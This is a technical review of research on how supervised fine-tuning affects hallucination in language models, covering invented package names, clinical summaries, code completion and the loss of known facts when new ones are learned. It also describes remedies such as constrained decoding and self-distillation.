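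The rate of invented names after `pip install` is therefore guaranteed to be zero. Liu and colleagues confirmed this on five models whose rates had been between 3.25% and 8.39%. HumanEval scores didn't change, because the restriction applies only inside installation commands. Responses took 7% to 28% longer.

This guarantee is narrow and covers only one hard constraint. It doesn't yet cover packages that a model lists in a configuration file. A model that is blocked from writing an invented name has to write another, and that package can exist but still be wrong for the job. The method also doesn't help once an attacker has registered an invented name, because the name is then on the list.

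Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, returned to fine-tuning and tried to avoid the damage to programming. In their method, adaptive unlearning, the model answers prompts that tend to provoke invented packages, and a program checks each name against PyPI. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{real}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \lambda_{\text{invented}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}} + \lambda_{\text{other}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$$

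Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}$ makes the real names in the answer more probable, and minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{invented}}$ makes the invented ones less probable. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$ covers everything else and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords the prompt and training continues on the new version.

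After training, the share of invented package names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 27.75% to 6.13% on a 16-billion-parameter one. In one example, when prompted about building a web framework, the model at first recommended "wsgi" and "asgi", neither of which was a real package. As training went on, the probability of those names fell towards zero and the probability of "uvicorn", a real package, rose, so the model was substituting real names and not just recommending nothing.

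When the researchers only reinforced real names, the rate was still 12.06% on the smaller model and 24.08% on the larger one. Training on correct answers alone was therefore not very effective here, at least with only 20 starting prompts. An early version without the $\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}$ term severely damaged the model's coding ability, which supports the forgetting explanation for the losses in 2025. With the term included, the average score on four coding tests rose slightly on the smaller model, from 67.0% to 68.6%, but fell from 77.4% to 73.2% on the larger one.

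### Summaries with unsupported details

Research on medical summaries shows that the effect of training on hallucination depends heavily on the target answers. *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used records from a Boston hospital. The model read the doctors' account of a patient's stay and wrote a short, plain-language summary for the patient. Any detail about the patient that the account didn't support counted as a hallucination.

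By this standard, 100 summaries written by the hospital's own doctors contained 286 hallucinations. Most of these were probably correct, because the doctors had seen the patient and the rest of the record and could mention a dose or a follow-up appointment that wasn't in the account. But a model trained on summaries containing details that aren't in the account learns to make up details of its own.

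The learned-guessing argument applies here too, although Goldberg didn't expect it to. His exemption for summaries holds only if the target answers contain nothing that isn't in the source.

Hegselmann and colleagues tested whether training on summaries without unsupported details reduces hallucination. Two sixth-year medical students marked the unsupported details in the 100 summaries, and the team removed or replaced them by hand. They then tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones. On 20 new cases, the copy tuned on the original summaries produced 2.60 hallucinations per summary, and the copy tuned on the cleaned summaries produced 1.55.

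The comparison is well designed because only the unsupported details differed between the two training sets. Such control is rare in the related field of code generation. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, and observed that few studies isolate one property of a dataset while holding the model and its use fixed.

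The test was small, though, and the number of hallucinations varied a lot between cases, so the difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets of summaries were independent. The comparison may be somewhat more precise because both copies summarised the same cases.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers didn't test Llama 2 without tuning. The result therefore shows that clean training data are better than unclean data, but not that tuning is better than leaving the model alone. Their results for GPT-4, which they prompted but didn't tune, suggest why that comparison matters. GPT-4 produced 0.45 hallucinations per summary with no examples, 0.70 after five original examples and 0.40 after five cleaned ones. Over 20 summaries, the cleaned examples prevented only one hallucination compared with using no examples, so they did little more than avoid the harm that the original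 ones caused.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, using the same data and a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. Clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which method had produced it.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported details | Contradictions of the source | Total |
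|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Self-refinement with a detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference tuning | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Supervised fine-tuning on the doctors' summaries nearly doubled the total number of errors, and the whole increase came from unsupported details. For instance, invented medical procedures rose from 2 to 11. The summaries also became more fluent, so the errors would have been harder for a patient to notice.

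If cleaning the data had the same proportional effect on this model as on Llama 2, it would reduce the 57 hallucinations to about 34, still more than the untuned model produced. The models are too different for this to be more than a rough estimate, but a large improvement over bad tuning can still leave a model hallucinating more than it did before any tuning.

The two successful methods didn't use the doctors' summaries as targets. In self-refinement, an automatic detector marks doubtful passages, the model rewrites them, and the process repeats. This produced 24% fewer hallucinations than prompting alone. Rewriting without the detector didn't reduce hallucinations, which went from 29 to 31. For preference tuning, Seethakantha and colleagues paired each first draft with its revised version and used DPO to make the model favour the revision. The tuned model produced 48% fewer hallucinations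 than the untuned one, without rewriting its output.

It's unclear what the model learned from these pairs. The best version used the MedCAT detector, which matches medical terms in the summary with terms in the source. When Hegselmann and colleagues tested a MedCAT detector on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of the passages it flagged were real hallucinations. If the detector was similarly inaccurate here, the model may have learned to stick to the source in general more than it learned from particular corrections. The tuned model's improvement was entirely in adding fewer unsupported details. Rewriting with the same detector had cut contradictions from 8 to 1, but the tuned model made 8 again.

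### Filling gaps in code

Code editors suggest code while a programmer types. A model takes the code before and after the cursor and fills in the gap. Suggestions have to appear within a few hundred milliseconds, so editors often use small models, which sometimes call functions or use variables that don't exist.

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 100,000 gaps from public code in eight programming languages. They also had three larger OpenAI models write plausible but wrong completions, such as a call to a method that doesn't exist. On Delulu, a test of 1,950 gaps that each have a tempting wrong answer, the share of completions that exactly matched the developer's code rose from 42.8% to 61.4%.

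In this main experiment, the target answers were all real code, and the model never trained on the synthetic hallucinations, despite the paper's title. Two other experiments used those hallucinations as rejected answers. ORPO, which combines SFT with a preference between two answers, scored 62.4%, less than a point above SFT in the same comparison. DPO scored only 24.2%, far below the untuned model.

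Erfanian and colleagues blame DPO's failure on completions that ran past the end of the gap. But removing the extra lines raised the Delulu score only to 25.8%, so they can't be the main reason. DPO trains on relative probabilities, so it may instead have made the correct code less probable while reducing the probability of the wrong code faster. The same method halved hallucinations in the medical summaries but failed here, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

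The amount of training data also mattered a great deal. The model scored 18.7% on Delulu with 5,000 examples and 26.9% with 20,000, both well below the untuned model. With 50,000 examples it scored 61.7%, about as well as with the full set.

A smaller model with 3 billion parameters also improved on Delulu, from 45.7% to 58.5%, but it got worse at longer completions. Its score on filling multi-line gaps in Python code fell from 27.1% to 11.0%, while the larger model's score on the same test rose. The researchers think the smaller model overfit to short answers, since nearly all the training answers were short.

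### Format, length and weak baselines

A model may score better after tuning because it has learned the expected format, rather than because it invents less. Erfanian and colleagues checked for this by cutting every completion to the same number of lines as the correct answer. This raised the untuned model's score from 42.8% to 48.8% and the tuned model's from 61.4% to 61.8%. So about 30% of the improvement from tuning came from learning where to stop, and the rest came from better content.

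The model may already have been able to produce some of that content before tuning. On a test of completing control-flow statements, such as loop conditions, the untuned 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.8%, while its untuned 3-billion-parameter sibling scored 34.7%. A larger model from the same family is unlikely to know so much less about loops. Tuning raised the larger model's score to 39.2%, but much of this gain was probably an existing ability that the original prompt did not bring out. Exact match is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because a completion can differ from the developer's code and still work.

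Conventions also affect the package results. Python's built-in modules don't need to be downloaded, so many of them aren't on PyPI. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that counting these modules as hallucinations raised the average hallucination rate of eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. *We Have a Package for You!* describes comparing names directly with the registry's list, so part of the improvement it reports may come from models learning to leave out built-in modules. But if these modules made up about a quarter of the apparent hallucinations, as they did in the later study, this couldn't account for the 83% fall in DeepSeek Coder's hallucination rate.

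Shorter answers are another possible explanation, since a summary with fewer details has fewer chances to get one wrong. But length can't explain the results for Llama 2. Its summaries averaged 98 words after tuning on the original data and 96 after tuning on the cleaned data, and both sets left out almost the same number of key facts. Seethakantha and colleagues don't report length for the preference-tuned model, but clinicians' ratings of relevance rose from 3.2 to 3.9 out of 5, which would be surprising if the summaries had lost important content.

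This explanation is harder to dismiss for packages, because the hallucination rate is the number of invented names divided by all the names a model gives. A model that recommended the same few famous packages for every problem would score close to zero. Among the original 16 models, those that named fewer distinct packages hallucinated less. The tuned models may have learned more real names, since most of their 560,000 training answers must have come from other models, or they may have narrowed their recommendations to names they already knew well. The published rates don't show which happened.

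Some improvements also look large only because the untuned model had a poor prompt or poor settings. In the study of eight models, always choosing the most probable token reduced the package hallucination rate from 24.7% to 19.3%, and retrieval reduced it to 11.5%. Comparing a tuned model only with an untuned model on default settings therefore overstates the benefit of tuning, because some of the gain is available with little effort and no tuning.

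This criticism doesn't apply to the 2025 package experiments, which used almost no randomness when asking for package names and compared SFT with retrieval. SFT clearly outperformed retrieval for DeepSeek Coder. For CodeLlama, SFT was better by about three percentage points, but it reduced the model's coding ability, which retrieval doesn't do.

For the medical summaries, choosing another model might have reduced hallucinations as much as tuning did. Gemma-3-4B, with half as many weights as Llama-3.1-8B, produced 15 hallucinations without tuning, the same number as the tuned Llama. One clinician checked Gemma's summaries and two checked Llama's, so this comparison is approximate. Preference tuning reduced Gemma's count only to 13, which suggests that tuning helps less when the starting model is already good.

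All these tuned models are small, and most are old. However, *LLM Ghostbusters* cites a 2026 evaluation which found that frontier models still invented packages, including a large set of names that every tested model invented.

### When tuning works

In all the successful experiments, the model could have justified the target answers from the information it had. For summaries, this is a stricter requirement than accuracy. Most of the details that Hegselmann and colleagues removed were probably true, but the model could not have known them from the source. A developer who checks training answers only for accuracy would leave them in.

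Being able to check answers automatically also helped. Package names are ideal for this because each one is either in the registry or not. *LLM Ghostbusters* suggests that adaptive unlearning could extend to bibliographies, technical specifications and formal proofs, but not to open-ended factual claims that no program can reliably verify. Even a registry check can fail if an attacker registers a package name the model invented before training starts, because the method will then reinforce the name it was meant to suppress.

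The test data also closely resembled the training data. The 40 test prompts for adaptive unlearning were rewordings of the 20 original training prompts, so the results show that the model could handle new phrasing but don't show whether it could handle new programming tasks. The medical studies used records from a single hospital for both training and testing. Erfanian and colleagues excluded overlapping files and repositories, but chose their training gaps using the same four categories of error as the test. None of these results gives a hallucination rate for programming or medicine in general.

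The results mostly fit Kalai and colleagues' theory. Every summary must stay within its source, and the code around a gap often determines what belongs in it, so a model can learn from some cases and apply the lesson to others. Package names are closer to arbitrary facts. A model can learn which names are common, but it has no rule for determining whether a plausible name such as "easyplot" is in the registry. Tuning greatly reduced the number of invented names, but only access to the list eliminated them.

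## Can fine-tuning add missing facts without damaging known ones?

Unlike package names, which follow conventions, many of the facts a company might want its chatbot to know follow no pattern, such as which engineer looks after which machine, so a model has to memorise them one by one. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model such facts, but in experiments, models that learned new facts this way began to give wrong answers to questions they used to get right. Schulman argued that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess, which may be part of the explanation. Newer experiments suggest that the larger part is interference, in which new facts disturb old ones that the model stores in a similar way.

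### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Researchers studying this must first find out which facts a model lacks. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did so by asking PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, the same questions many times. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns entries in the Wikidata database into short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

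For each question, the researchers used ten prompts, each with a different random set of four solved examples. The model answered each prompt once by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 more times with some randomness. The researchers used these 170 answers to sort the fact into one of four categories.

| Category | Most probable answers | Random answers | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
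| Highly known | All right | Any | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Some right | Any | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | None right | Some right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None right | None right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The unknown label seems accurate. After fine-tuning on other facts, the model got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

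Gekhman and colleagues also considered using invented facts, which would certainly be new to the model. But the claim that Barack Obama was born in London contradicts a fact the model has already learned, and training on it may not have the same effect as adding a fact it hasn't learned.

### What happens as a model learns unknown facts

The researchers built training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, then trained all the model's weights for 50 epochs (passes through the set). The test questions were about people and places that weren't in the training set, so the model couldn't have learned the answers from it. If test accuracy fell, the main reason had to be that the model was now getting known facts wrong, which is what the narrow measure of hallucination counts.

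The model learned unknown facts far more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had fitted most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm. If training continued, they became harmful, roughly in proportion to their number. The harm was clearest when the training set contained only unknown facts. The model tuned on that set answered 95.6% of highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 epochs.

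Gekhman and colleagues summarised the results from all the training sets and stages of training with a linear regression:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples that the model has fitted, divided by the size of the training set, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples. If half of the training set is known and the model fits only that half, the equation gives an accuracy of 40.6%. If the model also fits the unknown half, accuracy drops to 36.4%, so fitting the unknown half lowers accuracy by slightly more than fitting the known half raised it. These scores are low partly because the model didn't know a third of the test answers before fine-tuning.

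The damage also reached kinds of question that were absent from training. A model tuned on questions such as "Where was X born?" got worse at "Who founded X?" The equation for seven such kinds of question is

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.2 + 3.2\,k - 3.0\,u$$

With the same half-and-half training set, accuracy is 37.8% if the model fits only the known half and 36.3% if it fits both. Each unknown fact therefore does a little over a third as much harm as it did on familiar kinds of question.

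Early stopping is an easy precaution for developers whose data contain a few unknown facts. It doesn't help those who want the model to learn these facts, because it ends training before the model learns them. Gekhman and colleagues add that it may work less well when a model is learning many tasks, each with its own best stopping point.

Fine-tuning was better at making maybe-known facts reliable. The best training set consisted of maybe-known facts, and the model tuned on it answered 69.9% of maybe-known test questions correctly, compared with 60.1% for the model tuned on highly known facts. Both models did almost equally well on highly known questions. Training only on facts the model already answers perfectly therefore gives up some of the available improvement.

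### Damage before learning

Stopping fine-tuning early protects known facts only if the damage comes late, and it may come early. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of 64,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. Its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones.

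Zucchet and colleagues trace this to overconfidence. As soon as their model began learning facts about individuals, it also began making confident wrong predictions about people absent from its training data. Fine-tuning then had to undo those predictions before the model could learn the right ones, and the process damaged its existing knowledge.

The training data does not easily explain the contrast with PaLM 2-S, because fine-tuning PaLM 2-S on entirely unknown facts left its best-known facts almost intact at the early stopping point. A tiny model trained only on biographies may lose known facts more easily. Zucchet and colleagues also relied mainly on the probability of the right answer, which can fall far before the model's top choice changes. Their model still gave some correct answers even when its average loss had risen to about that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

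They also fine-tuned a model on people who appeared only rarely in its original training data. Accuracy on this group rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse. This agrees with the result for maybe-known facts: strengthening a fact the model has partly learned is much safer than adding a new one.

### Three explanations for the lost facts

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2024 experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model was trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on highly known facts held out of training. Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Learning new facts caused this loss, rather than fine-tuning itself, because accuracy had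 no such fall and ended at 96% when the training set contained only the known facts.

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points below the level they reached without new facts. Their accuracy fell more on facts they knew less securely, dropping 18 to 19 points on maybe-known facts.

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations. The first is learned guessing, as Schulman proposed. The second is limited capacity, which means that a model can store only so many facts, so new ones replace old ones. The third is interference, which means that storing a new fact alters weights the model also uses for similar old facts.

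To separate them, the researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were worded the same way for both types, and the model learned all of the invented facts in each case. Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. Training on places with random identifiers lowered it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many there were.

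If models lost old facts because they had run out of capacity, a million identifiers should have done as much harm as a million names. The same is true if the models had learned to guess, because both sets train a model to answer questions about unfamiliar places. Only the interference explanation predicts that the names would do more harm than the identifiers.

A further test replaced one or two pieces of each realistic name with random characters. After fine-tuning on 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 points for intact names, 7.2 with one piece replaced, 3.8 with two and 2.1 for random identifiers. The losses were larger for names whose internal representations were more similar to those of real cities before any tuning. Changing the answers from real countries to invented ones or random labels made little difference.

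This is strong evidence against limited capacity, at least up to a million facts, but weaker evidence against learned guessing. A model might learn to guess about things called "Loc_" without also guessing about Milan. More importantly, the test used only questions the model had been able to answer, whereas Schulman and Goldberg were worried about questions it couldn't. The training answers never included "I don't know", so the experiment couldn't show whether the model had become less willing to abstain. Interference can explain why models lose known facts even if training on unknown facts also teaches them to guess.

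### Small models trained on larger models' answers

An older experiment comes closer to testing Schulman's prediction because it allowed the model to abstain. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) used two of Meta's early LLaMA models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. Each model answered a large set of trivia questions. The researchers kept its correct answers as training targets and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then tuned one copy of the 7B model on its own targets and another on the 13B model's targets, which included facts the 7B model lacked.

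These are the results on 17,524 new questions after five epochs:

| Source of training targets | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 6,614 | 426 | 10,484 |
| The 13B model | 7,475 | 1,134 | 8,915 |

Averaged over the five epochs, training on the larger model's targets produced 125% more wrong answers but also 11% more right ones, so it isn't obvious that the small model got worse. Deducting one point per wrong answer gives the copy tuned on the larger model's targets a score of 6,341 in the table, against 6,188 for the other copy. If the deduction is three points, the other copy scores higher, with 5,336 against 4,073.

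Wee and Baghdadi conclude that the mismatch in knowledge caused the extra errors. But the 13B model's targets also contained fewer "I don't know" answers, because that model got more questions right. The small model may just have learned to abstain less often, regardless of which facts the targets contained. A fairer comparison would have kept the number of abstentions the same in both training sets. The result matches Schulman's prediction but doesn't show that his explanation is right.

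### How new facts interfere with old ones

Kaplan and colleagues model a language model's store of facts as an associative memory, which links each subject to an answer. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, a vector that represents its name inside the model. Each answer $y$, such as Italy, has a vector $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory is a matrix that adds up all the links:

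$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top$$

To answer a question about $x$, the model gives every possible answer a score, $s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$, and chooses the highest. One training step on a new subject $x_j$ with answer $a_j$ changes the memory by approximately

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\, k_{x_j}^\top$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. This changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ by

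$$\eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

The last factor measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Suppose Italy's score for Milan is 0.5 higher than Greece's, and each new Greek place the model learns narrows the gap by 0.1 times the overlap. With an overlap of 0.7, eight new places are enough to make the model place Milan in Greece, while with an overlap of 0.01 it takes more than 500.

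In practice, new facts have many different answers, so their effects partly cancel and leave a random disturbance whose size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h = \sum_j \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h} \rangle^2$. A known fact is more likely to be lost if $S_h$ is large and less likely if its answer had a wide lead over other answers. Differences in this lead would explain why maybe-known facts were damaged more than highly known ones.

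The researchers' measurements don't fit this formula very well. The average similarity between random identifiers and real cities was 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. A million identifiers should therefore have an average $S_h$ of at least 200,000, whereas the $S_h$ of 10,000 name-like places can't exceed 10,000. Yet the identifiers reduced accuracy by at most 4 points and the names by 10.3. Perhaps all names share a large common component that raises their measured similarity without causing interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it predicts the right order when the number of new facts is the same.

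Other evidence is mixed on where in the model the damage occurs. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, stayed stable while the old facts collapsed. A simple network without attention showed much the same collapse. This suggests that the damage occurs in the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had identified as a store of facts. But Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that models trained on unknown facts paid less attention to the name of the person in a question, and that accuracy fell along with attention. This is a correlation, so the weaker attention may not have caused the damage.

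### Which known facts are most at risk

Learning one fact can interfere with another even if the names in them look nothing alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts, linking any two that shared a person, place or thing. They used LoRA to teach four recent open models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then tested true facts up to five links away. About 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong.

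The rate was 64% when the names involved were spelled almost identically, but such pairs were under 1% of the total. Nearly 89% of the new errors involved names with little similarity in spelling, so comparing spellings is a poor way to predict which facts are at risk. This doesn't refute the interference account, because a model may represent "Milan" and "Turin" similarly even though they share few letters.

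A better predictor was how many other facts in the network had the same answer. Facts with popular answers were more likely to be lost in all four models, although people usually expect obscure knowledge to be the most fragile. But these experiments replaced known facts with falsehoods, so the results may not apply fully to adding true facts that contradict nothing.

The mix of facts in the training set also matters. Dang and colleagues invented people, each with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university. They taught a model most of these facts through further pre-training, so they could control which ones it knew before SFT. When they replaced all the training examples for one attribute with unknown facts, accuracy on known facts about that attribute fell by more than half. Even a small number of unknown facts did serious harm if the training set had no known facts about the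 same attribute. Keeping some known facts made the decline much more gradual.

Suppose a company adds the job titles of 200 new employees to a training set of 10,000 geography questions that the model can already answer. Only about 2% of the data is new, but none of the geography questions covers job titles, so fine-tuning could still badly damage what the model already knows about job titles.

### Adding facts with less damage

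Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation, a technique that keeps a model's predictions close to those of an earlier copy of itself. They first tuned the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained the model on known and new facts together, with a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions. Leaving aside a temperature setting that adjusts how sharp the predictions are, the loss is

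$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\left(p_{\text{frozen}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual SFT loss. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predicted probabilities match and grows as they move apart. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Fine-tuning can still make a new answer more probable, but any wider changes increase the loss.

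With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary SFT. The table gives the final scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| LoRA, best setting | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |
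| SFT without new facts | 95.8% | – |

LoRA and other methods that limit changes to the weights helped much less. On the interference account, this may be because even a small change to the weights can do a lot of damage if it affects a key that many old facts resemble. Self-distillation instead limits changes to the model's predictions. It worked equally well when the penalty covered only the 76 tokens with the highest probability under the frozen copy at each step, but it did not help when the penalty covered 76 random tokens. *MixSD* (2026) reports that a related method, which uses the model's own predictions with and without the new fact in the prompt, also balances learning and forgetting better than SFT.

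Training only the attention layers also protects old facts, but it does so by preventing the model from learning new ones. It suits a developer who wants to teach a format or style from data that happen to contain facts the model doesn't know. In the 7B and 8B models, though, limiting training to the attention layers was not enough to prevent forgetting, and the researchers had to train only one of the several matrices in each layer.

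Another approach is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, replay reduced the eventual loss of old facts but didn't prevent the initial collapse. Timing may help. Dang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding a small number of known facts near the end of training. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping predictions stable on a few facts reduced forgetting more when those facts had popular answers than when they were chosen without regard to popularity.

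All of these tests used training sets of plain facts. To see whether the remedies work on more typical data, Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. Under ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% after three epochs, then fell to 80% after five. Accuracy ended at 85% with self-distillation and 86% with attention-only training. Self-distillation improved response quality about as much as SFT did, and attention-only training improved it somewhat less.

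The difference is encouraging but small. The test had only 229 questions, and by the end of ordinary SFT the model gave six fewer correct answers than the original. Stopping ordinary SFT after three epochs would have preserved more facts than either remedy. But a developer who chose the stopping point by response quality would have stopped after the fourth epoch, when factual accuracy had already fallen back to 80%.

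### Whether the model can use what it has learned

A model that answers its training questions correctly has memorised the answers, but may not be able to use the facts in other ways. Models memorise new facts fairly easily. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), they learned up to 500 unknown facts perfectly, but forgot some facts they had reliably recalled before.

Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested for more than memorisation in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*. They tuned Llama-2-7B, a chat model from 2023, on 1,260 questions and answers about the Lamini software library. The tuned model answered about 80% of test questions correctly, but the test questions closely resembled the training questions. Nearly half of the correct answers also included unrequested details.

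The researchers then examined 39 names of functions and settings from the library. The purpose is clear from 23 of the names, such as `add_data`, and harder to guess from the other 16, such as `improve`. Each name had to pass one test before moving on to the next.

| Test | Descriptive names | Uncommon names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 of 23 | 3 of 16 |
| Produce the name from a description | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
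| Pick the name from five similar ones | 1 of 9 | – |

The model seems to have worked out most of its descriptions from the names. On the last test, it got one of the nine right, while random choice would have got about two. The study's most striking result is that the model failed to produce any uncommon name, but only three such names reached that test. Only `filter_fn` passed all three tests. When asked, the model agreed that this function and one from another platform were both used for filtering data, but it then denied that the two had anything in common.

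Porwal and colleagues didn't test whether the new training damaged older knowledge, and they warn that 1,260 examples may be too few to teach a model the material. Still, many companies have about this much documentation and might tune a small model on it in the same way. A test set that resembles the training data would give them a misleadingly good result.

### Larger models and longer answers

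Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. The few tests on larger models don't suggest that the problem disappears with size. Dang and colleagues confirmed their main findings on a model with 32 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 2 to 31 billion weights, and the smallest was the most resistant to errors spreading from one fact to another. There are no comparable experiments on the leading commercial models, which are far more capable than any of these.

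The answers to short factual questions are easy to check, but such questions leave out much of what chatbots do. A biography or a medical explanation contains many facts, some known to the model and some not, so sorting training examples into four categories is much harder. Gekhman and colleagues say their advice to filter out unknown facts still needs testing on longer answers. The Alpaca experiment trained the model on longer answers but again tested it with short questions.

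Some of the lost facts may also be recoverable. Kaplan and colleagues note that fine-tuning could make a fact harder for a model to recall without erasing it. They tested only models that answer without reasoning first, and other research has found that reasoning can help models recall facts they would otherwise miss. A reasoning model might therefore lose less than these experiments suggest.

The narrow measure of hallucination also counts what a model loses but not what it gains. In the main experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary SFT added about 7,600 facts, but the model lost about 15% of its highly known facts of the same kinds. If it knew more than about 50,000 such facts, it lost more than it learned. Self-distillation added nearly as many facts with a loss of about 2%, which would raise that threshold to over 370,000.

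## Does the improvement carry over to other tasks?

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks well outside the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek Coder solved only half as many programming problems after SFT on lists of package names, and PaLM 2-S got worse after learning unknown facts, even at kinds of question that its fine-tuning set didn't include. Improvements might also carry over to other tasks if fine-tuning weakens a general tendency to guess. But if it only adds to the examples a model has seen, the model will keep failing on prompts just outside the expanded training distribution.

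### A patch that covers little more than its examples

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small transformers from scratch so they could control what the models had seen. The tasks used two operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before its answer. This is a simple form of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps.

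The models solved every problem that used a combination of operations from their training data. One model had trained on every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that combination it always wrote the right intermediate string, but it gave the right answer only 0.01% of the time, apparently because it then applied the alphabet shift instead of moving a letter again. Those few right answers were accidental, because the two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, such as ANAN. Another model trained on the two operations in one order and was tested on the reverse order. Its answers were all right because the order doesn't affect the result, but its intermediate strings were all wrong.

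With supervised fine-tuning, the model quickly learned an unseen combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the data. But in a related experiment with unfamiliar strings, tuning helped only on strings close to the tuning examples, and accuracy stayed at its lowest level once the strings differed from those examples by three edits. Larger models learned the added examples sooner but failed in the same way outside them. Zhao and colleagues therefore call fine-tuning "a patch, not a panacea" and think repairing every failure this way is unsustainable.

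They also offer a theorem. If the loss on any example is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{test}} \leq \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected loss on test problems, $\hat{R}_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. The theorem adds little to the experiments. It gives an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't rule out a model that does well far from its training data. For a completely new combination, $\Delta$ is 1 and the limit is at least $2B$, although the loss can't exceed $B$ anyway.

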